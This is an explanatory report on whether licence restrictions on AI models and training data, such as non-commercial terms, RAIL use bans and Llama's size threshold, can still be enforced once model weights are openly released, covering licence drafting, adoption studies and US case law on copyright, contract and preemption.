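# Whether purpose restrictions on data and models hold after model weights are released

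## What a purpose restriction is, and what changes when weights can be copied

A purpose restriction limits what people may do with a dataset or a trained AI model. Most are use restrictions, which are terms in the licence under which the owner publishes the work. For example, *The Commercial Tax* (2026), a paper on search benchmarks, notes that Microsoft offers MS MARCO, a body of text used to train and test search systems, for "noncommercial research purposes only". Other owners forbid particular applications, such as surveillance, or require large companies to negotiate separate terms.

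Purpose restrictions are older than modern AI. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) points to ordinary software licences that limit a program to internal use or to certain countries. AI models raise a harder problem because once a developer publishes a model, anyone who has the file can copy it, alter it and run it out of the developer's sight. Whether a purpose restriction still has any effect then depends partly on the law and partly on what anyone can observe or undo.

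### Weights, training and derivative models

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight. To train a network, a developer feeds it examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A language model's basic training task is to predict the next word of a text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage, pre-training, that uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Further training then makes the model usable, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.

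Copying a model costs far less than training it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger of its two models took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The finished model has about 117 billion learned numbers, takes up roughly as much disk space as a dozen high-definition films, and runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The training data usually stay with the developer. The licence is a separate document, and the program that loads the weights runs the model the same way with or without it.

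Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. A hospital might do this to teach a general model the language of radiology reports, and someone else might do it to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. The result is a derivative model, meaning one made by altering another. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, also lists other kinds of derivative in its guide for uploaders, *Model Cards*: adapters (small files of extra weights that change the original's behaviour), quantized versions (which store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware) and merges of two or more models.

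It is not always clear what counts as a derivative work. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, and the new model may contain none of the old model's weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes distilled models, and even a model's outputs, among the things that might count. If a licence does not mention them, people can dispute whether it covers them.

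### Hosted access and download

Under hosted access, people use a model while its weights stay on the provider's servers. They send requests through a website or from another program and get answers back, so the provider can see the requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what else the provider can do: limit how fast someone uses the model, investigate abuse, close an account, update the safeguards or withdraw the model.

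None of these powers extends to a copy that someone has downloaded. When OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights, it acknowledged that it could neither add protections afterwards nor revoke access if attackers altered the models. A company can publish the weights of a closed model at any time, but it cannot recall an open-weight model (one whose weights the public can download), whatever the licence says. A platform such as Hugging Face can delete its own copy. Bengio and colleagues write that this deters casual users, but that a determined person can still find a copy that someone else has stored or uploaded elsewhere.

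Hosting does not give a provider complete control either. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that customers have used hosted fine-tuning services to override a model's safeguards, and that a provider can see little of what its customers do with the answers. Gated release is a middle course, in which the developer gives the weights only to applicants who accept terms or win approval. Under the process in Meta's Hugging Face download guide, applicants supply their details, accept the licence and wait up to a few days for a review. This gives Meta a record of who applied, but does not let it see what an approved applicant does with the file.

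### Four kinds of restriction

A research-only release allows research and forbids other uses, especially commercial ones. For instance, Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging asks people who want its datasets to sign a research use agreement. Some owners want to keep the commercial market for themselves, while others fear misuse and want to keep the work among researchers.

Non-commercial terms instead prohibit business use. A volunteer who runs a free public chatbot would break a research-only term but probably not a non-commercial one. The usual standard text is the Creative Commons licence CC-BY-NC-4.0, which NVIDIA chose for NV-Embed-v2, a model that helps search systems match questions to documents. The restriction came from the training data, which included MS MARCO. *The Commercial Tax* quotes an NVIDIA representative explaining that the company could not call the model commercial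 because it had trained it on non-commercial datasets. NVIDIA directs businesses to a separately licensed, paid product.

A third approach is to ban listed uses and allow all others, including commercial ones. Contractor and colleagues drafted sample clauses. One bans the use of an object-recognition model in law enforcement and surveillance. Another bans using a weather model trained on data from the north-eastern United States to make forecasts for other regions, so a ban can also keep a model away from work it does badly. Responsible AI licences (RAILs) combine such bans with broad rights and a duty to pass the bans on. Other developers put the list in a separate acceptable use policy. Vague wording can make a ban ineffective. Most people can persuade themselves that they comply with the licence for JSON, a common data format, which says "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil".

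Some terms apply only to large companies. Meta's Llama 2 licence requires a company whose product has more than 700 million monthly users to apply for a special licence, according to *The Challenge of Identifying the Origin of Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025). The 2026 licence for Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, sets a revenue threshold for companies that sell others the means to run or fine-tune language models. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, it must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 or a derivative commercially. Purely internal use is exempt. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, writes that the earlier Kimi K2 licence only required large firms to display the model's name in their products, which is a duty to give credit rather than a purpose restriction.

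One licence can contain several of these terms. Meta's Llama licences, for example, have included both banned uses and a size threshold. A term's survival depends more on whether it is a commercial limit, which protects somebody's income or bargaining position, or a safety limit, which aims to prevent harm. Non-commercial and size-triggered terms are commercial limits, banned uses are mostly safety limits, and a research-only term can be either. All of these terms conflict with the open-source principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose, as *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) points out for commercial restrictions and use bans. This conflict is one reason "open-weight" and "open source" mean different things.

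### One model and its holders

Suppose a university laboratory trains a language model called Heron. It keeps the training data private and uploads the weights to Hugging Face, where anyone can download them without requesting access. The licence forbids commercial use and the use of Heron to write fraudulent messages. It also has a flow-down clause, which obliges anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to impose the same restrictions.

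From then on the laboratory sees mainly a download count. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* page explains that the site counts downloads on its own servers and collects no information from the user. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the daily figures do not distinguish ten downloads by one person from single downloads by ten people, though organisations on a costlier plan can buy a log of individual requests with identities removed. In *Analytics for model downloads*, a thread on the site's forum, a publisher named James asked who was using a model with a million downloads and was told that, for privacy reasons, the site does not log which user downloads which model.

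A programmer downloads everything the laboratory uploaded for Heron: the weights, the licence and the model card, which is the page describing the model. She fine-tunes Heron on customer-service conversations and uploads the result as Heron-Desk, filling in the base model and licence on the new model card herself. If she names Heron as the base model, the laboratory can find Heron-Desk by searching the site for Heron's derivatives. If she leaves that entry blank and selects a permissive licence, the laboratory may never learn that Heron-Desk exists, and the next person to download it may never see the laboratory's terms.

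The next person works for a hosting company, which receives the altered weights and whatever licence the programmer attached, quantizes the model to save money, and sells access to it by the request. Somebody can again read the requests and close accounts, but this company has never dealt with the laboratory. The laboratory can tell from the company's public price list that it sells the model, if the model has a recognisable name. Real hosts can also appear quickly. When Willison wrote about the release of Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, already listed seven providers. Such a listing shows who is selling a model, but not the terms on which they hold it.

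The customer at the end of the chain types a question and receives an answer. He doesn't receive the weights or a copy of the laboratory's licence, and any terms he has accepted are the hosting company's. If he asks for fraudulent messages, the company might notice, but the laboratory would not. A more careful fraudster would download Heron-Desk and run it at home, where neither the company nor the laboratory could see what he was doing.

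### What a restriction needs in order to survive

The laboratory's limits hold along this chain only if the terms reach and bind the person who has the weights, someone can detect a breach, and a remedy then has some effect.

People who intend to comply only need to know the terms. Contractor and colleagues observe that companies' lawyers review licences before staff adopt a tool, so many restrictions work without a lawsuit. The rest of the list matters when people would rather not comply.

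Terms reach a holder when each person in the chain passes them on. In the Heron example, the programmer, one step from the source, might not pass them on. Restrictions on training data need an extra step, because the model's licence has to carry them over from the dataset's licence, and the model's users may never see the dataset.

The hosting company can know about a term without being bound by it. An owner can sue for breach of contract or for infringement of intellectual property. A contract claim requires that whoever holds the weights agreed to the terms, and the hosting company made no agreement with the laboratory. An infringement claim requires no agreement, but the owner must have an intellectual property right in the weights, and Chae and colleagues note that no settled precedent says whether copyright covers them.

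Detecting a breach depends on how much of the use happens in public. Contractor and colleagues note that an owner can spot a stolen photograph online far more easily than an unlicensed copy of spelling-correction software. A model is more like the software in this respect. Breaches of commercial limits may be easier to detect than breaches of safety limits, because a business has to advertise to its customers, whereas a fraudster has every reason to hide. A licence can require audits or regular usage reports, but only holders the owner already knows will file reports.

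A remedy may also help an owner who set a commercial limit more than one who set a safety limit. If a company breaks a commercial limit and then pays for a licence, the owner gets roughly what it wanted. With a safety limit, the harm may already have happened, and a judgment against one holder does not remove the other copies.

A developer can also try to make the forbidden use technically impossible, without relying on any of this. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns the skill, or aim for tamper resistance by training the model so that its limits withstand later fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues point out that nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned, although a user may still be able to supply the missing information in a request. This approach suits safety limits much better than commercial ones. A model that can draft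 a good letter for a charity can draft the same letter for a bank, so removing the skill would take it from both. A commercial limit would need some technical control over who can run the weights, or where. Staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step, only delays when strangers hold copies.

Different kinds of evidence bear on each part of the problem:

| What has to be true | Evidence that bears on it |
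|---|---|
| The terms reach the holder | Licence texts, audits of model repositories, histories of research releases that spread |
| The terms bind the holder | Legal analysis, court decisions on licences and training data |
| Someone can detect a breach | Experiments with model fingerprints (traits that identify copies and derivatives), histories of known breaches |
| A remedy changes something | Court and regulatory decisions, including model deletion orders (orders to destroy a model built from wrongly used data), and what happened to the copies afterwards |
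| Or: the forbidden use is technically impossible | Experiments in which researchers try to remove built-in limits, tests of controls on where weights run |

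## What the licences say and how widely they are used

### The RAIL proposal and its variants

By 2020, companies and governments had published dozens of ethical guidelines for AI that nobody could enforce. That year, Contractor and colleagues first circulated a proposal to turn such guidelines into licence terms, so that the owner of a model could sue someone who ignored them. For example, the Montreal Declaration, a statement of principles for AI, opposes systems built to spread "untrustworthy information, lies, or propaganda". The proposal's matching sample clause forbids users to enable the spread of such material. If users discover that they are doing so by accident, they must take countermeasures, including assigning people to stop it.

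The proposal includes a full sample licence adapted from Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence that allows any use. If someone uses the software for a banned purpose, the owner may end the licence, disable the software through instructions built into it, and demand the return or destruction of every copy. The owner may also post a notice of the breach on its website for a year.

The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* (2022) set out a naming scheme for the licences that followed. The prefix "Open" means that the work is free of charge and that recipients may relicense it on any other terms if they keep the licence's bans on certain uses. A final letter shows what the bans cover: D for data, A for applications, M for models and S for source code. OpenRAIL-M is therefore a free model licence that includes safety limits but doesn't restrict commercial use.

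Other RAILs do contain commercial limits. The licences for OPT-175 and SEER allow only research. SIL International, which releases language models for indigenous languages, restricts commercial use to prevent companies from exploiting the models without benefiting the communities concerned, rather than to protect its own income.

### OpenRAIL-M, clause by clause

BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration, first wrote a RAIL for its language model BLOOM and then generalised the text so that others could use it. The image generator Stable Diffusion was released under a closely related licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), dated four days after BigScience's general version.

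The grant gives everyone a free, worldwide and "irrevocable" right to copy, alter and redistribute the model, subject to the licence's other terms. It doesn't cover the training data. The licence defines derivatives broadly, including models trained on the original's outputs to perform similarly, so as written it covers distilled models. Distribution includes offering the model as a hosted service. If the university laboratory in the earlier example had used this licence for Heron, the company selling access to Heron-Desk would count as a distributor even though it never hands over the file.

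An attachment to the licence lists thirteen banned uses. Some are specific, such as interpreting medical results, impersonating people without their consent, or predicting that someone will commit a crime. Others are very broad, including any use that breaks any applicable law. Another ban covers placing generated content in any context without clearly disclosing that a machine produced it. Read literally, this applies to an office worker who sends an unlabelled email that the model drafted. The ban on medical advice has no exception for a hospital whose doctors check every answer. In its accompanying questions and answers, the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* (2022) advises people whose harmless use is banned to ask the licensor for permission.

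The flow-down clause obliges anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to include the bans "as an enforceable provision" in any agreement governing its use. They must also supply a copy of the licence, mark the files they changed and require their users to obey the bans. They may otherwise set their own terms, so a company could fine-tune a model licensed under OpenRAIL-M and sell the result under a licence that forbids resale. BigCode, the project behind the code-writing model StarCoder, later loosened the clause in its own version of the licence, which also accepts a similar provision "that accomplishes the same purpose".

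BigScience claims no rights in the model's outputs, but it makes users accountable for what they generate and forbids using it in ways that break the licence.

Under the clause on updates, the licensor reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and to update the model electronically, and users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. In a review published by SonarSource, a software company, a lawyer calls this in some ways the most radical clause in the licence, because it gives an outsider control over systems that a business is running. The lawyer also notes that the licence leaves unclear which version a company should use if it has added a feature that the official update deliberately blocks. The remote powers have little practical effect on downloaded weights.

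OpenRAIL-M has no general termination clause. It expressly ends only the patent licence, which a holder loses by suing someone for patent infringement over the model. By contrast, the sample licence of Contractor and colleagues gives the owner a list of powers after a breach. Whether breaking a ban in OpenRAIL-M ends the copyright permission anyway depends on how a court reads the words "subject to".

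People may discover a harmful use only after a model is out, as the blog post *Behavioural use licensing won’t fix the negative impacts of AI* (2022) points out. The owner can then add a ban to the next version of the licence, but the original grant is irrevocable, so existing holders keep the terms they already have.

### Llama's policy and the differences in wording

Meta lists banned uses in a separate acceptable use policy, which is part of the Llama licence. Chae and colleagues compared the consequences of a breach under several such documents. A breach of the Llama 4 policy leads to termination, while the terms for Stable Diffusion and Google's Gemma models provide for restrictions on use.

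Llama 2's list of prohibited uses differs from BigScience's. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) compared seven licences and found several restrictions only in Llama 2's. One prohibits using personal information to infer more about someone without their consent. Another prohibits failing to tell users about known dangers of a system built on the model. Llama 2 also bans military uses, which the OpenRAIL-M attachment does not mention.

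Even where two lists address the same harm, their scope can differ. OpenRAIL-M forbids using a model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", while the Llama policy covers "harassment, abuse, threatening, or bullying". A restaurant critic who uses a model to write a fair but scathing review may be disparaging the chef, but is probably not bullying him. Google's policy for Gemma differs from both, prohibiting content that encourages hatred or helps people to bully others.

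McDuff and colleagues sorted 77 clauses from the seven licences into 22 restrictions. Almost all the licences address discrimination, disinformation and lawbreaking, most address privacy, and only some address health and military uses. The licence for the Falcon models lists notably few restrictions. Nearly every clause simply prohibits a use, though a few add exceptions.

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* measured how similar licences are by the share of two-word sequences their clauses have in common. Most licences overlapped by at least 10% with at least one other, and some used almost identical language. This is good evidence that drafters copy from one another, but weaker evidence that the clauses mean the same thing, because changing one word can alter a ban's scope and clauses with the same effect may share few words.

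The same researchers ran a website that generates RAILs from ten fixed clauses and fifteen optional ones. Between March 2024 and May 2025, people used it to create 308 licences, excluding obvious tests, and about half of them customised the selection of clauses. The research-only version was the most popular, so many developers who came for a list of banned uses evidently also wanted to limit commercial use.

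### The Montreal Data License

Limits on commercial use also have drafting problems. In *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses*, Benjamin, Gagnon and colleagues (2019) reviewed the terms of datasets that AI researchers commonly use and found that "commercial" and "research" were too vague to apply. It is unclear whether basic research at a company counts as commercial use, whether university research does if the university later patents the results, and whether a use that began as non-commercial can become commercial.

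Their answer, the Montreal Data License, replaces those labels with a menu of rights. It asks what someone may do with the trained model and its output, instead of who they are:

| Right over the data | Reuse the trained model | Use its output | Give others the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | No | No | No |
| Research | Yes | For research | No |
| Publish | Yes | For research and publication | For research and publication |
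| Internal use | Yes | Inside the organisation | No |
| Output commercialisation | Yes | Yes, including for customers | No |
| Model commercialisation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Benjamin and colleagues illustrate the rights with a database of past share trades. A firm with only the benchmark right could test which of its trading models performs best on the data, but would then have to delete the weights it had trained. With the internal use right, it could use the model's predictions to trade with its own money. It would need the output commercialisation right to sell predictions to customers, and the model commercialisation right to sell them the model.

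The right to publish includes a flow-down term, which on paper extends the dataset's limit on commercial use to the weights of trained models and to anyone who receives them. A researcher may release a model trained on the data, but recipients may use it only for research or further publication. Ordinary non-commercial dataset terms are often unclear about whether the limit covers trained models.

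The Montreal text also covers termination, which OpenRAIL-M mostly omits. The rights it grants are "perpetual and irrevocable" by default, but any breach ends the licence. BigScience seems to have known the text, because its definition of a model's output is almost identically worded, but OpenRAIL-M has no equivalent sentence about breach.

### How many models carry these terms

Three studies of Hugging Face give an idea of how common use bans are:

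| Study | What the researchers counted | Date of the data | Share with use bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues | 174,163 model repositories with a listed licence | January 2024 | 24.0% under RAILs |
| *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* | 1.7 million models, almost 650,000 of them with a licence | 2025 | 12.1% under RAILs |
| Chae and colleagues | The 500 most-downloaded models | 11 January 2026 | 21.2% with an acceptable use policy |

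McDuff and colleagues collected licence labels through Hugging Face's programming interface. In September 2022 they found 209 repositories under RAILs, about 1% of the total. By January 2023 there were 4,035, and a year later 41,700, which made RAILs the second most common licence type after Apache. Another 3,566 repositories used the Llama 2 licence, which they counted separately although it also bans certain uses. Including these would raise the share to about 26%.

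Much of this growth came from Stable Diffusion. Image generation was the most common purpose of the models under these licences, and each modified version uploaded under the same terms added one to the count. When the researchers ranked licences by downloads instead, RAILs fell to fourth place. A repository count therefore gives too much weight to a popular model's many little-used descendants.

The number of models under licences with use bans probably rose between January 2024 and 2025, even though their share fell sharply to 12.1%. The 2025 paper also gives a share of 61.5% for open-source licences. That would be more than a million models if the percentages covered all 1.7 million models, but fewer than 650,000 had any licence, so both percentages must refer to licensed models. On that basis, about 78,000 models had use bans, well above the January 2024 figure, and their share fell because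 the number of models under other licences grew faster. The comparison is rough because the 2025 study used "RAIL" for any licence with use bans, including Llama's, which is a wider definition than the 2024 study used.

More than a million models in the 2025 count had no listed licence, and neither study can show what terms, if any, their makers intended to set. Where a licence is listed, it is only what the uploader entered, which may differ from the terms of the base model.

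Chae and colleagues looked at 500 models, a much smaller group that accounts for far more use. Of these, 17.8% had custom licences with use bans built in, and another 3.4% were Gemma models with a separate policy. Permissive open-source licences covered 61.4%. The share of models with use restrictions depends heavily on what counts as having a policy. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but the researchers left it out because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Counting it would almost double the share, from 21.2% to about 40%.

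The three percentages do not form a trend, because the first two describe the licences that uploaders choose, including thousands of hobbyists, while the third describes the most downloaded models. The third figure suggests that only a minority of models have use bans, even among prominent ones, and that a few developers account for most of those bans.

### Objections to the drafting

In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell examined what the flow-down clause requires. A distributor must make the bans enforceable, but the text doesn't specify who may enforce them, and it doesn't clearly oblige anyone to do so. If Heron carried this licence and a customer of the hosting company used the model to write fraudulent messages, the laboratory might be able to sue the customer, or only the company, or neither. The customer's victims might also have a claim if a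 court decided that the licence existed partly for their benefit. Mitchell could not tell from the text which of these answers was right.

Mitchell found a similar problem in the sentence under which distributors must "require" their users "to comply". Lawyers would normally write that users must agree to comply, because a contract depends on agreement. It is also unclear whether requiring compliance means warning offenders, threatening them or taking them to court. Mitchell writes that he could draft a stronger licence that obliged distributors to bind their users, enforce the bans and report suspected breaches to the original developer. It could also give people harmed by a breach the right to sue.

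The list of banned uses is also open to argument. The SonarSource review notes that criminal and product liability laws run to hundreds of pages, and the court decisions interpreting them run to thousands more. A one-page list covering the same subjects is likely to ban some harmless uses and miss some harmful ones. Each project can also edit the list, so a developer who combines two models may face conflicting bans.

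The review's most useful point is that some users are more likely to obey a licence than others. Hospitals and makers of medical devices have compliance departments, so the ban on medical advice is likely to influence them. People who persistently harass others don't read licence agreements, and a software author is poorly placed to pursue them. If that is right, a safety limit works best where the risk comes from a respectable organisation using a model carelessly. Commercial limits have an advantage over safety limits because most of the companies they target have lawyers.

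The RAIL Initiative accepts part of this criticism. It leaves enforcement to each licensor's discretion and argues that the bans deter people even when unenforced, because a licensor could always enforce them. It also warns that the bans alone may not prevent misuse of an openly released model.

McDuff and colleagues propose standard clauses to reduce confusion. Developers would choose from a common list, adding terms for fields such as medicine where needed, and software would scan a project's components for conflicting licences. The four developers they interviewed supported this kind of help. One said their team lacked the expertise and resources to handle licensing. Standard wording would make licences easier to compare, and courts could interpret one text instead of hundreds. But it would not answer Mitchell's questions unless someone first rewrote the ambiguous clause.

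*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* proposes public channels for reporting licence violations and technical methods for tracing models and their outputs. Existing scanners can show that a program contains code under a RAIL, but they are less able to show what someone is doing with it. The proposed tools could help a small laboratory that cannot monitor its own releases, but they would depend on somebody noticing the misuse.

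### Why these licences do not count as open source

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires licences not to discriminate against any person, group or field of activity. OpenRAIL-M does not meet this definition, despite its name, because its ban on medical advice excludes a field. Non-commercial terms fail for the same reason, and a user threshold like Llama's discriminates against large companies. The definition rules out such limits whether they are meant to protect income or prevent harm.

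Companies that insist on complete freedom in running their systems will try to avoid licences that restrict use. These licences can also conflict with others when developers combine components. For example, the GNU General Public License, version 3, forbids anyone to add restrictions when passing on the software, so a developer cannot attach use bans to code received under it.

Some developers pair an open-source licence with a separate list of banned uses, as Alibaba does with Qwen. Chae and colleagues argue that this undermines the bans. The licence, Apache 2.0, already gives users broad rights whatever their purpose, and its redistribution rules don't allow further limits on use. A user who relies on the licence can reasonably say that Alibaba has already permitted a banned use.

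Other developers have dropped their bans. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model with use restrictions but chose the permissive MIT licence for R1. The Allen Institute for AI moved its Dolma dataset to a licence without use bans, which allowed it to release its OLMo models under Apache 2.0. Stable Diffusion's developers switched to an open-source licence and later returned to a RAIL.

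In the European Union, the choice of licence can also affect a developer's legal duties. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build on them. Chae and colleagues explain that models under a "free and open-source license" are generally exempt if their weights and information about their architecture and use are public. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, whatever their licence. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act sets its own test for the exemption, so a model that fails the OSI's definition may still qualify, but a small developer has a reason to avoid any licence term that puts the exemption in doubt.

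## Whether a model licence binds whoever holds the weights

To enforce a licence, a developer needs a legal claim against the person who has the weights. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) examine the possible claims under US law and conclude that most would face serious difficulties. When they wrote, no developer had asked a court for damages or an injunction (an order to stop) over a breach of its terms, so their conclusions are predictions based on disputes over software, song lyrics and social media posts.

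### Whether copyright covers weights

Copyright would be the most useful claim, because it works against anyone who copies the file, including people who never saw the licence. But US copyright protects only works by human authors. In 2023 the US Copyright Office said that AI-generated material meets this requirement only if a person exercised "creative control" over the work. The Office compared someone who prompts an image generator to a client instructing a commissioned artist, because the user specifies what to depict and the machine determines how.

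Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to training. A developer chooses the data and the training method, but an algorithm, rather than an engineer, sets the strength of each of the model's billions of connections.

Weights are also functional, which is an obstacle to copyright in both the US and Europe. The US Copyright Act excludes any process, system or method of operation from protection, and courts have refused to protect the purely functional parts of programs. The EU's highest court has ruled that expression dictated by technical function is not original enough for copyright. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* (2024) explains that a weight is a simple instruction that a developer can express only as a number.

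The best argument for copyright protection is that weights resemble object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), a federal appeals court held that copying object code can infringe copyright even though people cannot read it. Someone who downloads a model also copies an unreadable file in full. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. This reply is weaker where engineers edit a model's behaviour directly, but such edits affect only a small part of that behaviour.

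A developer could instead claim copyright in its selection of training data and argue that the weights derive from it. The Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that a telephone directory was not creative enough to protect, and automated filtering of text from across the web may not be either. Even a creatively chosen dataset would give its owner no rights over the weights unless they were substantially similar to the dataset.

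A developer could also contrive a copyright claim over the weights by writing some text, training the model to memorise it, and then arguing that the weights contain a copy. AI companies are unlikely to try this, because authors and publishers are suing them on the theory that models contain copies of their works. The Decoder reports that courts in Munich and London have split on that theory.

Copyright probably protects the software that runs a model, but this gives the developer little control because other programs can run the same weights.

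No US court has settled the question. Chae and colleagues also consider copyright in weights unlikely, but they cite Henderson and Lemley for this, so the two papers should be counted as one opinion. If that opinion is right, it undermines both permissive and restrictive licences, because an open licence grants permission to do what copyright would otherwise forbid. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The Jungle Bird, El Diablo, and the Zombie* points out that most open licences have no effect on material that copyright and related rights do not protect. Someone who ignores the terms then loses nothing, because they never needed the permission.

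### Conditions and covenants

Even if copyright protects the weights, breaking a licence term is not always infringement. US courts hold that a breach can be infringement only if the term is a condition, meaning a limit on the permission to copy. Breaking a covenant, which is a separate promise, supports only a contract claim.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) concerned free software for controlling model railways. A company had copied some of its files without the credits and notices that the licence required. The licence allowed copying "provided that" users met its terms. The Federal Circuit, a specialised federal appeals court, held that those terms were conditions of the permission to copy, so the software's author could sue for copyright infringement.

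*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) reached the opposite result on a different kind of term. Blizzard forbade players of its online game World of Warcraft to use bots, programs that play automatically. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that this ban was a covenant. Breaking a licence term is infringement only if the breach involves something copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying, altering or distributing the work. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement by forbidding it in the licence.

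Heron's ban on fraudulent messages looks much like Blizzard's ban on bots. A fraudster runs the model in the same way as an honest user, and whether a letter is truthful doesn't matter under copyright law. OpenRAIL-M makes its grant "subject to" its terms, but under the Ninth Circuit's test that wording might not be enough to make a breach copyright infringement. Heron's flow-down clause is closer to the terms in *Jacobsen*, because it governs what people must do when they distribute copies.

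Copyright could support a ban on commercial use in some cases but not in others. The hosting company in the Heron example copies the weights and alters them by quantizing, so a court could more easily connect its breach to copyright. A company that only runs the model to sort its own invoices is closer to the player with a bot. Copyright would therefore probably support some commercial limits better than most safety limits.

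### Whether the holder agreed to the terms

A contract can restrict the use of material that has no copyright, but only if the user agreed to it. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit distinguished several ways of presenting terms online. Courts generally enforce terms that a user must click to accept, but they do not enforce terms that are merely posted on a website. Terms that appear beside a sign-in button, with a notice that using the site means accepting them, fall in between.

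Henderson and Lemley report that anyone who downloads Llama or Stable Diffusion models from the official pages now has to accept the terms. Heron's licence is a file that downloaders don't have to open. The laboratory could easily strengthen its position by making them click to accept it. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) found that all 86 generative AI tools it studied came with online terms, which US courts treat as contracts. But these were widely available tools, whose providers can show the terms to each new user. The publisher of a model can show its terms only to people who use pages it controls.

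In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California rejected Meta's contract claim against a company that collected public posts from Facebook and Instagram. The court reasoned that the company could reach those posts without logging in or having an account subject to Meta's terms. Someone who downloads an unofficial copy of a model can make a similar argument, since they got the file without going through the page that asks users to agree to the licence.

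Contracts also bind only the people who make them. A flow-down clause extends the terms to later recipients only if every distributor obeys it. If the programmer who made Heron-Desk had accepted Heron's licence and then left out its terms, the laboratory could sue her for breach of contract, but it would have no contract with her customers. Some courts have enforced restrictions that stay with a particular object or piece of software when it changes hands, but Henderson and Lemley write that courts dislike such restrictions when the claimant does not own the object or software. A developer could distribute a model in a program that required users to click to accept the terms each time it started, but a user could open the same weights in another program.

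Even if a model licence is a valid contract, the developer may recover little in damages for a breach. A reader commenting on *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions"*, a post on the Indian law blog SpicyIP, argues that damages for breaking a use policy would usually be zero. On this argument, contract damages compensate a party to the contract, but the breach would harm a third party, such as the victim of a fraud. The developer could still ask for an injunction. The objection applies mainly to safety limits, because when a company breaks a non-commercial term, the developer can cite the licence fee it would have charged as its own loss.

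### When copyright law blocks a contract claim

In the United States, even someone who clicked to accept a licence may have a defence called preemption. The Copyright Act overrides state-law claims, including some contract claims, if they enforce rights equivalent to copyright. This can happen even when copyright does not protect the material, because Congress left facts and ideas free for everyone to use, and a private contract that restricted them would defeat that purpose.

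The law firm Skadden (2024) explains that courts usually look for an "extra element" that makes a claim different in kind from copyright infringement. Appeals courts disagree about whether a contractual promise alone counts as one.

*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) is the leading case for enforcement. ProCD sold a database of telephone listings on disc, with a licence that limited the cheaper version to non-commercial use. Zeidenberg bought that version and sold access to the listings online. The Seventh Circuit enforced the licence, reasoning that a contract affects only the people who make it, whereas copyright binds everyone. The case quite closely resembles a dispute over a non-commercial model licence, because it involved a large collection of probably uncopyrightable data and a limit on commercial use.

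The Second Circuit took the opposite approach in *Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of breaching the site's terms by copying its transcriptions and showing them in search results. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it could not sue for copyright infringement. The court held that copyright law preempted the contract claim because Genius was trying to control copying.

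Both courts tested for express preemption by comparing the contract claim with the rights copyright grants. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup of the federal trial court in San Francisco instead tested for conflict preemption by asking whether the claim would obstruct the aims of copyright law. Bright Data had copied public posts from X, formerly Twitter, and sold them. X held only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts, yet it wanted to stop others from copying them. Alsup found that X's terms would also remove the public's right to make fair use of the posts, and would restrict material Congress had left free, such as usernames and like counts. He distinguished a contract negotiated by two companies from standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people.

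The law professor Guy Rub, writing on Eric Goldman's blog in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We’ve Been Waiting For*, welcomed the decision for addressing the right question. He noted that many Ninth Circuit rulings had rejected express preemption as a defence to contract claims, and that Judge Alsup's approach let him avoid those rulings. Other judges do not have to follow the decision, because it came from a trial court.

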